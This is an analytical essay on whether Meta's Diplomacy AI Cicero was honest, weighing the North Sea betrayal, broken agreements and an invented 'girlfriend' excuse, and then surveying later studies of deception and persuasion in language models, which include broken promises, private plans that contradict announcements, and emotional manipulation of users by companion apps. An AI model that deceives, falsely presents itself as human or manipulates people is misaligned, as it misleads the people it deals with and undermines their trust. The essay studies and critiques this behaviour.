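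Patience was perhaps the easiest quality for Cicero to replace. A person whose plan is falling apart has to control frustration to answer a sixth suspicious message politely. Cicero had no known frustration to control, and a separate machine handled each conversation. Its planner also rated moves by the expected final score, so it could pass up a quick capture if the resulting position looked worse. In five-minute turns, this steadiness was probably an advantage over tired or hurried people, although no experiment has separated its effect from that of Cicero's better moves.

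Even so, Cicero did not model how a relationship might develop, so it had nothing like the patience that keeps a person working on a friendship that has not yet benefited them.

### Borrowed emotion

Cicero learned from millions of human messages and about 125,000 human games, and the people who produced them had feelings. Many of them presumably thanked allies because they were grateful and struck back because they were angry. So although Cicero had no emotions and people still allied with it, a critic can say that its success depended on the emotions of those earlier players and doesn't show that alliances can do without emotion.

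Cicero also benefited from the emotions of its opponents, who were people and could be reassured by a friendly message or hesitate before betraying a helpful neighbour. Frank's theory says that an alliance is safer when both partners have such feelings, and in Cicero's alliances with people, the human partner still had them.

DORA, which was trained purely through self-play, did badly among people, but this only partly supports the critic. DORA lacked every human convention, including those that have little to do with emotion, so its poor results do not show how much of what it lacked comes from emotion.

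The usual reply is that borrowing from people who have emotions is enough. A system can win allies if it has the right skills during the game, however it acquired them. A cook who has lost the sense of smell can still make a good dinner from a recipe that someone else perfected by tasting. Likewise, Cicero didn't need to feel gratitude to know when people say thank you, or anger to expect a counterattack.

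The reply is right about capability. The league games show that a player can cooperate with people well enough to win without any known feeling during play, at least in short, anonymous games. The critic is also right about where that capability came from. Cicero's results cannot show that thanks, promises and reprisals would have developed among players who had never felt anything, or that these customs would survive if such players became the majority.

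DeepMind's programs come closer to testing that, because they made and kept agreements only with each other and had no emotional language to copy. But they also began by imitating human moves, and the researchers modelled the sanctions on how people stop trusting or punish those who break promises. Without those sanctions, breaking agreements gave a program a large advantage.

Borrowing also limited Cicero to Diplomacy. Marcus and Davis were impressed by the system but stressed how much of it people had built for this one task. Its designers had divided it into specialised modules before training began. They also added thousands of expert judgements of its messages and many artificial data sets. Marcus and Davis found it in some ways closer to older, hand-designed AI than to systems that learn nearly everything from data.

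Their test case is a change of rules. Someone could retrain AlphaZero, a system that learned entirely by self-play, to play Go on a slightly larger board with little extra human work. A human Diplomacy player could probably cope with a new map, but Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch, and its designers would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games. This estimate is the two writers' best guess, but it follows from how heavily Cicero's training depended on the names and conventions of the standard board. They thought the general approach might carry over to tasks like negotiating a team's schedule, though perhaps not much of the particular design.

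*Democratizing Diplomacy* showed in 2025 that general language models could play the game without a custom design like Cicero's. But they provide no cleaner test of whether alliances need emotion, because they also learned from text written by people.

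## Was Cicero honest?

Cicero was usually honest in the narrow sense that most of its messages matched the orders it was planning when it wrote them. It did much worse by a stricter standard, which also requires a player to keep promises, warn allies when plans change and not make up stories. Much of the dispute about Cicero comes from people using evidence about the strict standard to answer a claim about the narrow one.

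### Meta's claims

The Science paper contains the most careful version of the claim that Cicero was honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Mike Lewis, one of the lead researchers, went further on Twitter when Meta announced the system. He wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". He added that "sometimes it changes its mind", a qualification that Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* also quoted. Two weeks later, MetaAI_Official told Reddit users that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead people.

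Lewis's word "all" was too strong. Roughly 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league did not match its plan, judging by the team's test of its filter for contradictory messages. That is a little over one per game. The estimate is rough because the test used an early version of Cicero and the team set the filter's threshold using the test messages. Some of the contradictions were probably harmless confusion, like the message in which Cicero objected to a move it had suggested.

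The phrase about backstabbing is harder to defend. Cicero's planner chose its attacks because it predicted that Cicero would gain from them, and it took account of any conversation in which Cicero had made an agreement with the victim. If a program like Cicero can do anything intentionally, it attacked intentionally. Lewis could more fairly have said that Cicero was not yet planning the attack when it made the promise.

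Press coverage made stronger claims than Meta had. Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* said that Cicero does not lie and that its designers had made it "totally honest". Meta AI did, however, present Cicero's use of honesty as one of its strengths as a player.

### Honesty about the current plan

Cicero's planner produced only one set of orders for its own units, and the dialogue model wrote messages to fit those orders. The researchers chose a single plan specifically to avoid inconsistency between Cicero's words and its behaviour. A liar also needs a false plan to tell people about, and no step in Cicero's planning searched for one that would be useful to announce.

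However, this arrangement covered only the current turn's orders as they stood when Cicero wrote a message. Cicero might recalculate its plan a minute later and drop a support order that an ally was counting on. The model that controlled when Cicero wrote received the conversation and the board position but not the planned orders, so dropping a plan did not prompt Cicero to tell the ally. One of the additional rules made Cicero write to players with whom it planned to cooperate, but no matching rule made it write when it cancelled that cooperation.

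Promises about later turns had even less behind them, because the planner had not checked whether Cicero would want to keep them.

Cicero could also mislead people by leaving things out. The value filter could discard a message that revealed an attack to its victim, and Bakhtin and colleagues defended withholding such information as part of good play. Andrew Goff told Vice that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. Keeping quiet about an attack is not a lie by most definitions, but it is harder to excuse if Cicero had earlier assured the victim that the border was safe, because Cicero is then failing to correct a belief it created.

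Cicero's messages probably matched its plans least when it was planning an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes took the dialogue model outside its training, because people rarely tell their victims that an attack is coming. The model therefore had few honest messages from attackers to imitate.

The value filter could then make the problem worse. Suppose Cicero plans to attack England and the dialogue model writes eight candidate messages. One reveals the attack, six are vague and one mistakenly promises peace. The false promise would probably do most to keep England from defending itself, so the value filter would rank it highly and reject the honest message. The check for contradictions should catch the false promise, but in the team's test it missed about a third of such mismatches. Cicero could therefore be more likely to send the false promise than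 the honest message, even though deception was never part of its plan. The published results don't show how often this happened.

### The price of a promise

The previous section described how weakly Cicero's bonus for human-like orders held it to a promise. If u is the expected share of the final score and τ is the anchor policy's probability, Cicero would break a promise when

u(break) − u(keep) > 0.003 × log(τ(keep)/τ(break))

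Suppose that France, played by Cicero, has promised England to keep its fleet out of the Channel. With invented probabilities, the anchor policy gives 0.9 to orders that keep the promise and 0.01 to an attack through the Channel. The right-hand side is then

0.003 × log(0.9/0.01) = 0.003 × 4.50 ≈ 0.0135

Cicero would attack if it expected to gain more than 1.35 percentage points of the total score. The promise accounts for only part of this threshold, because people might have been unlikely to attack anyway. If the anchor policy had given 0.5 and 0.2 before the promise, the threshold would already have been about 0.3 points, so the promise would have added about 1.1.

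The league's scoring rule shows how small this threshold is. In the invented final position used earlier, the players held 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. If the player with eight takes one from the player with six, the first player's share rises from 64/238, or 26.9%, to 81/244, or 33.2%. One centre at the end of the game is therefore worth about 6 points to that player, more than four times the threshold. A centre captured early is worth less because the player may lose it again, but the expected gain from a promising attack could still easily exceed the threshold.

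The gain needed for Cicero to break a promise also rises very slowly as betrayal becomes rarer. If people attacked only once in 10,000 such cases, the threshold would still be just 2.7 points. For Cicero to give up a gain of 10 points, the anchor policy would have to assign keeping the promise about 300 trillion times the probability of breaking it.

Cicero usually promised what it was already planning to do, so something had to change before it would break a promise. The promise itself could change the other player's behaviour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Cicero expects a score of 0.20 from staying out of the Channel and 0.19 from attacking, because the English fleet will probably defend. It promises to stay out. England believes this and announces that the fleet is going north. Attacking is now worth 0.225 and staying out 0.205. The gain of 2 points exceeds the 1.35-point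 threshold, so Cicero attacks.

Cicero's promise matched its plan at the time, but England's trust then made the plan obsolete. A person might foresee the temptation to break the promise and either refuse to make it or decide in advance to keep it. Cicero did neither. Its value filter estimated how the recipient would react to a message, but it treated Cicero's current orders as fixed and did not check whether a trusting reply would give Cicero a reason to change them.

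A system can send only sincere promises and still end up attacking the people who believe them, but this outcome was not inevitable. In the truce example described earlier, England agreed to leave the Channel and Cicero withdrew its own fleet as agreed.

### The North Sea case

The best-known evidence against Meta's claims comes from *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues. They examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it had become "an expert liar" despite Meta's efforts. The journal *Patterns* published a version of the survey in May 2024.

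Two of Park and colleagues' examples come from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. According to them, Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea, where England stood in the way. Cicero then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. After convincing England, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero did not simply change its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before making its agreement with England.

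The essay *we need to talk about cicero* describes the messages a little differently. In its account, Cicero first asked Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea, then agreed to support England there, and finally told Germany to move in, adding, "England thinks I'm supporting him". The difference matters because a question does not commit anyone to an invasion. If Cicero and Germany had only discussed the idea when Cicero wrote to England, Cicero might still have been planning to give the support.

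The order of the messages therefore proves less than Park and colleagues suggest. Cicero could have planned with Germany, switched to helping England after England wrote, and switched back after Germany's next message. This would be strange in a person, but it is a real possibility for Cicero because it recalculated its plan so often. The essay concedes that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since the result for England is the same.

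Another possible explanation is that Cicero was divided into separate machines. The one writing to England could still have been using an old plan after Cicero had reached an agreement with Germany. Two machines could then make incompatible promises at almost the same time, even if no plan included both.

The dialogue model could have written the message about what England thought without having planned the deception. The message looks like the most damaging evidence because Cicero appears to gloat over a false belief, but it was an accurate report to Germany. When the model wrote it, its input included Cicero's conversations with all six players, and therefore the promise to England. The model had also been trained on millions of messages between human players, who often write such things when they are plotting together.

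Deciding between these explanations requires a record of Cicero's intent when it wrote to England. If its planned orders included support for the English fleet, the promise was sincere and Cicero changed its plan later. If they already included the joint attack with Germany, the message contradicted its plan. In that case, the other candidate messages would also be needed to tell whether the value filter had selected the false promise for its effect on England or the dialogue model had made a mistake.

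Park and colleagues base their argument on the messages and do not report these intents. Researchers could partly reconstruct them, since Cicero is available to run and Wongkamjan and colleagues have already recorded its intents in other games. Cicero made many random choices, so a rerun would not reproduce the original exactly, but repeated runs from the same position and conversation would show how often it planned to support England.

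Even on the most charitable explanation, England was deceived in the ordinary sense, because it held a false belief that Cicero had caused. Cicero's promise was in the conversation history it received as input, and it told Germany, but not England, that the promise no longer held. This is good evidence against describing Cicero as an honest ally. It is much weaker evidence for the claim by Park and colleagues that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance, because the planner had no way to represent an alliance as something to build and later exploit.

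Cicero finished game 438141 with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say its deceptions helped it win by that much. That may be true, but a few exchanges are not enough to show how much the deceptions contributed.

### Broken agreements with England and Russia

In the other example from the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this betrayal, but do not claim that Cicero was insincere from the start.

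Cicero most likely changed its plan. Agreements about such zones usually cover several turns, but Cicero's planner calculated only the current one. Cicero could have agreed to the zone while planning to keep its troops out that turn, then found a better option as soon as the position or the conversation changed. Its agreement may also have been less of a commitment than England took it to be. A comment quoted in *we need to talk about cicero* suggests that Cicero might have promised such a zone simply because successful players tend to use that phrase in that position. To find out, researchers would need Cicero's intent at the time of the agreement and the orders that followed. If Cicero's planned orders already sent a unit into the zone when it agreed, the agreement was false.

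In a different game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite having a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero answered, "To be honest, I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey," and added that it had expected Russia to attack Austria next.

The attack may again have come from a changed plan, but Cicero's answer raises a separate problem, because the dialogue model did not receive the planner's reasons. Its input listed moves without the probabilities and expected scores that had led to them. The forecast from the previous turn was also unavailable, because Cicero kept no record of why it had acted. The answer is still sensible and could be correct, since the planner did predict whether neighbours would attack, and a forecast of a Russian attack could well have led Cicero to strike first.

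The model therefore wrote the kind of explanation a person would give in that position. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it was generally poor at explaining complicated moves, and that Cicero's intents gave them little control over its explanations. Yet according to Vice, a Meta video presented Cicero's ability to apologise for an attack and explain its tactical reasons as a way to keep good relations with other players. Such an explanation may well restore trust, but the player cannot tell that what follows "to be honest" is a guess.

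Whether Cicero's explanation was accurate depends on the planner's prediction for Russia on the turn of the attack. The explanation was accurate if the planner gave a high probability to a Russian attack, and false if it predicted that Russia would keep the peace. An accurate explanation would be mostly due to people and the planner often attacking for similar reasons. The dialogue model could not have checked the explanation in either case.

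### The girlfriend excuse

During another game, Cicero's computers were down for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's lead developers, made the exchange public in 2022, and Park and colleagues took the example from her.

The statement was plainly false, and a change of plan cannot explain why, because the statement was not about a plan. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it more as a person. In an appendix, they go further and say that Cicero sent the message because it had the goal of winning by building trust.

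Nothing in the published design supports this explanation, since neither the planner nor the value filter estimated trust. The excuse looks like another personal detail that the dialogue model invented by imitation and the team's list of blocked words missed.

A log of the candidate messages could still test the claim. If the value filter was applied at that moment and scored the excuse higher than more honest candidates, the excuse was selected partly for its predicted effect on the other player. Without such evidence, it is the clearest example of a falsehood that was not selected for its effect. It would also have been the most serious falsehood if the player had believed it, because it supported the belief that Cicero was human.

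### Must a deceiver intend anything?

Meta did not address any of these cases in its reply to the survey. A spokesperson quoted in FinTech Weekly's *Is AI lying to me* called Cicero "purely a research project", said that the models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and added that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. These points concern how dangerous Cicero is and leave open whether it was right to describe it as largely honest. Peter Park, the survey's lead author, told the same outlet that he had found Meta's language suspiciously rosy for a game in which backstabbing is so important.

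The two sides also used different definitions. On the traditional definition, a person lies by saying something they believe to be false and intending the listener to believe it. Lewis's word "intentionally" reflects this definition. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system meets their definition if its behaviour follows a pattern that people would call deceptive in a human, even if it has no beliefs or intentions.

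Other researchers have also tried to define deception without requiring intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, bases its definition on signalling theory from animal research. For example, a hoverfly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds without believing anything about them. The survey counts an AI system as deceptive if it induces false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits it. Wongkamjan and colleagues define deception even more broadly, as saying something to alter another person's belief. Read literally, that definition includes honest warnings, but in practice the researchers compared players' statements with their plans and actions.

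Critics object that intention matters. When the survey appeared in Patterns, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* quoted Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, who questioned whether the systems had acted intentionally. *The evolution of deception* (2021) similarly distinguishes artificial agents that learn a deceptive policy and "mindlessly apply it" from agents with deceptive intent, which could reason about how to mislead someone.

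Cicero does not fit neatly into either group. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) cites it as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This is only partly right, because Cicero explicitly predicted its opponents' moves, and its value filter predicted how a message would change those moves. But it had no explicit model of its opponents' beliefs, which a deceiver in the full sense tries to manipulate.

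Park and colleagues answer the objection about intention with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. On one version, a system has beliefs and desires if they are needed to explain its behaviour well. Stricter versions also require internal representations with the right properties. They think some current systems may qualify, but their definition does not depend on this.

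The explanatory test gives different results for different parts of Cicero's behavior. The planner's predictions and preferences explain why Cicero attacked Russia, and calling them beliefs and goals would be reasonable shorthand. They don't explain why Cicero told the story about the girlfriend. Imitation fully explains that message, and adding a desire to build trust predicts nothing further. Functionalists therefore have little reason, by their own standard, to attribute that desire to Cicero.

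Park and colleagues' definition also requires that the false beliefs be systematic, and their evidence for this is thin. They describe several striking cases but do not report how many promises they checked or how many Cicero kept. In the 24 later games, Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in a smaller share of Cicero's messages than of people's, although their software was unreliable at detecting them. This result cannot rule out deception, but it makes Park and colleagues' claim of "a clear pattern of failing to uphold commitments" look overstated unless human players also show such a pattern.

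The broader definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system like Cicero, because England loses the same centre whether Cicero lied or changed its plan. But the cause matters more when trying to improve the system, because different causes need different remedies. Making Cicero announce cancelled plans, or giving more weight to promised moves, would have dealt with changes of plan but not with invented phone calls.

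### How honest are human players?

How honest Cicero seems also depends on whether one compares it with an ideal partner or with the people it played against. MetaAI_Official argued that many players lie, but that the best players lie very rarely because it destroys the trust they have built.

Measuring honesty requires some record of what players were thinking. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published about 17,000 annotated Diplomacy messages and used them to develop a program for detecting lies. A person can label a message as a lie when sending it, because the sender knows whether it is true. The nearest equivalent for Cicero is to compare each message with the intent behind it.

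Players in the 24 later games labelled their own messages, marking about 2% of those to each other and 5% of those to Cicero as lies. These rates are not directly comparable with the estimate at the start of this section that about 1% of Cicero's messages contradicted its plan. Players could mark a false declaration of friendship as a lie, whereas the test of Cicero's messages covered only mismatches with its planned orders. It would have missed invented excuses, insincere-sounding promises about next year and anything Cicero left out. The 1% estimate is evidence that Cicero rarely misstated its current orders, but it cannot show that Cicero was more honest overall than people were.

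Goff made the bolder claim to Vice that Cicero played better when it did not lie. He said that the dialogue model had to overcome all the human lying in its training data, and that Cicero did better even when it openly told players it was attacking them. In his view, a player who is honest about an attack is more believable when promising peace. This is sensible advice for people who play each other repeatedly, but the published tests offer little support for it in Cicero's case. In the simulated games, a version without intents or message filters, whose words matched its plans less closely, scored about as well as the complete system. Those games involved only programs, so people might have reacted more strongly.

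*we need to talk about cicero* argues that occasional deception must improve results in Diplomacy and that Cicero's success is evidence for this. The argument is circular, because a program can win despite some of its habits. Cicero's advantage came mainly from its moves, and its results alone cannot show whether more or less honesty would have helped.

The essay argues more convincingly that lying in a game that permits it is fairly harmless, and that developers who treat all deception as equally shameful have a reason to describe it with euphemisms such as "changing one's mind". Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told FinTech Weekly that honesty can conflict with other qualities people want in an AI system and that deceit can sometimes be desirable. If Meta had said that Cicero sometimes broke its word, as the rules of Diplomacy allow, its claim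 would have been easier to defend.

### Not telling players about the machine

The rules of Diplomacy allow players to lie about their moves, but they don't determine whether researchers may conceal that one of the players is a program. People at Meta decided to conceal this about Cicero, so we can judge the concealment without asking whether a program can have beliefs or intentions.

The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game let them play against AI agents, but it did not tell the league players that Cicero was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues explained that they wanted to find out how well Cicero could pass for a person when players had not been warned, and that they expected disclosure to make the comparison between Cicero and human players unfair. Players would have tried to identify the machine, as some had in the team's earlier experiments,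 and then favoured it or turned against it.

Later evidence supports the expectation that disclosure changes how people play. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university article about the 24 games, reports that people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI. A league with full disclosure would therefore have measured instead how well Cicero did against people who treated it as a machine.

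After the experiment, the researchers told all the participants that they had played with an AI agent. They asked players for consent to publish their conversations with Cicero and gave them ways to contact the team directly.

The evidence that justifies the concealment scientifically also supports an objection to it. If people would have played differently had they known, then the information mattered to them, and the researchers withheld it for that reason. Asking for consent after the game could protect a player's messages from publication, but it was too late to give the player a choice about spending two hours negotiating with a program, or to undo the effect on the player's place in the league. The website's general notice may not have helped much, since a user who read that certain kinds of game included AI agents could reasonably have assumed that a league of human players did not.

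Park and colleagues do not discuss Meta's reasons, but their proposals conflict with what Meta did. They call for "bot-or-not" laws to ensure that people can clearly distinguish AI systems and their output from humans. Bakhtin and colleagues mention requiring bots to be disclosed in commercial and political uses as a protection against manipulation. They evidently regarded research in a board game league as a different case.

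That view has some merit. The stakes were low, the games were anonymous, and the players had chosen a game in which they expected strangers to mislead them. The site's users also seem to have taken it well. Vice reported that the community was extremely receptive to the researchers, who had helped modernise the site's interface, but its source was a co-owner of the site who had worked with Meta on the project.

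The researchers could have reduced the problem without revealing Cicero in each game. For example, they could have told everyone who joined the league that some games over the next two months would include a program, and let people decide whether to play. This would have made players more suspicious, which would have weakened the test of whether Cicero could pass for human. It would have affected the comparison of scores less, because players would still not have known whom to suspect.

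The excuse about the girlfriend shows why withholding the fact that Cicero was an AI was partly active. The researchers did not disclose its identity in individual games, but Cicero talked to the players throughout, using a model trained to write like a person. When a player asked about an absence, it made up details of a human life. Because the experiment was undisclosed, each invention of this kind also helped hide that Cicero was a machine.

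## What does Cicero suggest about machines manipulating people outside the game?

When they published Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues listed the misuse of "goal-oriented dialogue technology" among their ethical concerns. A program that pursues a goal through conversation could teach someone a skill or help defraud them. Cicero could do neither, because it had learned about people's behaviour only from Diplomacy, so the concern was about systems that might come later.

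A system built to influence people outside the game would need a clear goal, a way to predict how a person will respond, and a way to use that prediction to choose its words. Fraud has a clear goal, since the victim either transfers the money or doesn't. Teaching is harder to score, because a pupil may seem to understand a lesson and forget it within a week. Cicero had a clear goal and useful predictions, but apart from its mild value filter, it made little use of them in choosing its words. A program built to defraud people would have to search for the wording most likely to work.

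Diplomacy also made prediction unusually easy. The rules fix the score, and the team could simulate as many extra games as its computing resources allowed. The planner only had to compare a few dozen sets of orders for each player. Outside the game, someone who gets a call claiming to be from the bank can hang up, ask a daughter for advice, demand a name or pretend to look for a card. A program would need records of many such calls and how they ended to predict which of these will happen, as Cicero had records of 125,000 games.

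Cicero's opponents expected deception, which probably made them harder to fool than people who trust the person they are talking to. But they had joined the league to make deals with strangers, and they risked only a game if they misjudged one. The five-minute turns also left them little time to check what they were told. This time pressure may carry over outside the game better than the other conditions, since fraudsters also tend to rush their victims.

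Cicero's design would therefore be hard to reuse for fraud. The risk now comes mainly from general language models, which don't need special training for each task.

### General language models at the board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested such models on the full game. Each model received a text description of the board and a list of legal moves, and could exchange messages with the other players before giving orders. To compare models, the researchers had each one play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral. Larger models generally did better, and the two highest scorers were OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2.

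The researchers also measured how well four models kept their word. In eight games per model, they had another language model pick out France's promises and judge whether its next orders kept them. On average, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Share of promises broken | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
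|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The paper interprets this as a sign that the models understood the strategic downsides of their promises and broke the ones that would have restricted them most. Mistakes are at least as likely to explain part of it. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but a promised support order has to match the other player's move exactly. The models often got such orders wrong, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of all their orders. The judging method counted a failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason. The rates of broken promises also can't be compared with Cicero's, because Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments as a share of all messages.

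Good relations may even have held o3 back. It built up large armies but stayed on friendly terms with the other players. It scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2 in games with talk, a difference that could easily be chance, but 3.1 points more in games without talk. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Alternatively, Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking.

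A separate test of persuasion began from a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey was told to win the others over by one of several methods. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. The largest shifts came from a fake administrator's command to obey. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, so the ranking applies to one small model, and a person would probably dismiss the fake command.

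The online publisher Every ran a more public version of the experiment, also called AI Diplomacy, in which a language model played each country. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* (2025) describes dozens of games that lasted up to 36 hours each. The makers wrote in their launch text, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, that o3 lied and backstabbed its way to victory, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These are the impressions of people promoting their project, and the description of o3 doesn't quite fit its friendly relations in the other study. That study does give some support to the remark about Claude, since most models came to rate the other players as enemies as they gained supply centres, and Claude 4 Opus was the exception.

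General models can evidently make and break alliances without a purpose-built planner. They played only against other machines, so these games cannot show whether people would have believed them.

### Promises and private plans

People could dispute whether Cicero planned to deceive England because they had no record of its intentions. Researchers can ask a general language model for such a record by having it write a private plan before it acts. *When Agents Lie* compares these plans with what the models announced publicly in repeated games. One game was based on the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a bill equally are each tempted to order something expensive. When models went back on an announcement, they had usually written the deviation in their private plan beforehand. In the conditions with the most deception, they had done so for more than 90% of deviations.

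Cicero's messages were supposed to match its one plan, but the general models in these games often wrote one plan and announced another, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by lying. A written plan may not reveal everything that led to an action, but it does rule out the possibility that the model only changed its plan after the announcement.

Other studies also find frequent broken promises, with large differences between models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in six games, in groups of three to five players, and collected 20,428 cases in which a model's action differed from its public announcement. It concludes that the models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

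In *Four Bridges* (2026), one informed agent could warn or mislead three others, who risked entering a room where they would die. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company, from 59% to 100% for Claude models and from 6% to 90% for GPT models.

Some of what these studies count as lying would pass for ordinary play. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what simulated players declared they would do next with what they then did. Without permission to lie, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% with permission. Most of the false declarations were bluffs, in which a player threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the announced target. A player that doesn't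 carry out a threat may have lied or changed its mind. Permission had little effect on the players' tendency to promise peace and then attack, the behaviour most like a stab.

Models can also deceive together. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) describes matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team has to hide its leader from the other players. He found that models could invent cover stories on the spot and coordinate them with their partners, though they were weaker at planning over a long game. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares language models with people in the party game Mafia and concludes that the models deceive better. But those models played with each other, so the result doesn't establish that they would fool human players.

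### Persuading people on real questions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap with four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or one of several commercial language models. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

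The researchers sought out strong human opponents. One group was made up of the top performers in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The most persuasive people in these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
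|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their own past conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

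The newer systems are strong at persuasion, which Cicero did badly. Its attempts to change people's moves succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts. The tasks differ, though, because Cicero's targets were rivals who stood to lose by believing it, while the participants here lost nothing by agreeing with a stranger about public policy.

### Facts or feelings?

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, because earlier research, including their own, had found this to be the best strategy. That research had also found that conversations changed people's minds more when they contained more checkable claims.

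The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. To find out whether volume explained the AI's advantage, the researchers made it wait as long as a debater and write replies of about the same length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

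Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up. The slowed-down AI differed from the normal one in both speed and length, so the experiment can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, but its result and the pattern across the 13 groups both suggest that they did.

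Warmth seems to have mattered less. When the researchers restricted the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned fell by about 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by about 7. Participants also found the restricted AI more humanlike, but this evidently did not help it persuade them. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

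Cicero fitted its requests to each player, but the AI in these experiments could win by quickly giving everyone a great many arguments. A would-be manipulator may therefore not need the detailed prediction of people's behaviour that made Cicero so hard to build.

The last experiment tested whether the effect extended to money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. People who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every tactic the researchers asked about, including stirring their emotions, though people who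 have just given money may rate their partner well on everything. The canvassers worked by text, where much of their experience may not have helped them.

Most of the influence had faded when the researchers contacted the participants in the opinion experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation may still be enough to defraud someone or influence an election the next day, but lasting changes of opinion would probably take repeated contact.

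The participants had volunteered for paid studies and read the messages attentively, which few people do with a campaign text. They were also talking to strangers, so we can't tell from these studies how much a system could influence someone who already regards it as a friend.

### Emotional appeals when people say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer that kind of relationship. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied 1,200 farewells across six popular apps and found that 37% of the apps' replies used one of six emotional tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt, with lines like "You're leaving already?" Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

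A language model wrote the users' side of these conversations, including the farewells that the abstract calls "real". The apps' replies were genuine and came after only four exchanges, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship. The 37% is a share of farewells, not of all conversations. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, people explicitly said goodbye in 12% to 23% of cases, and more often when the conversation was long.

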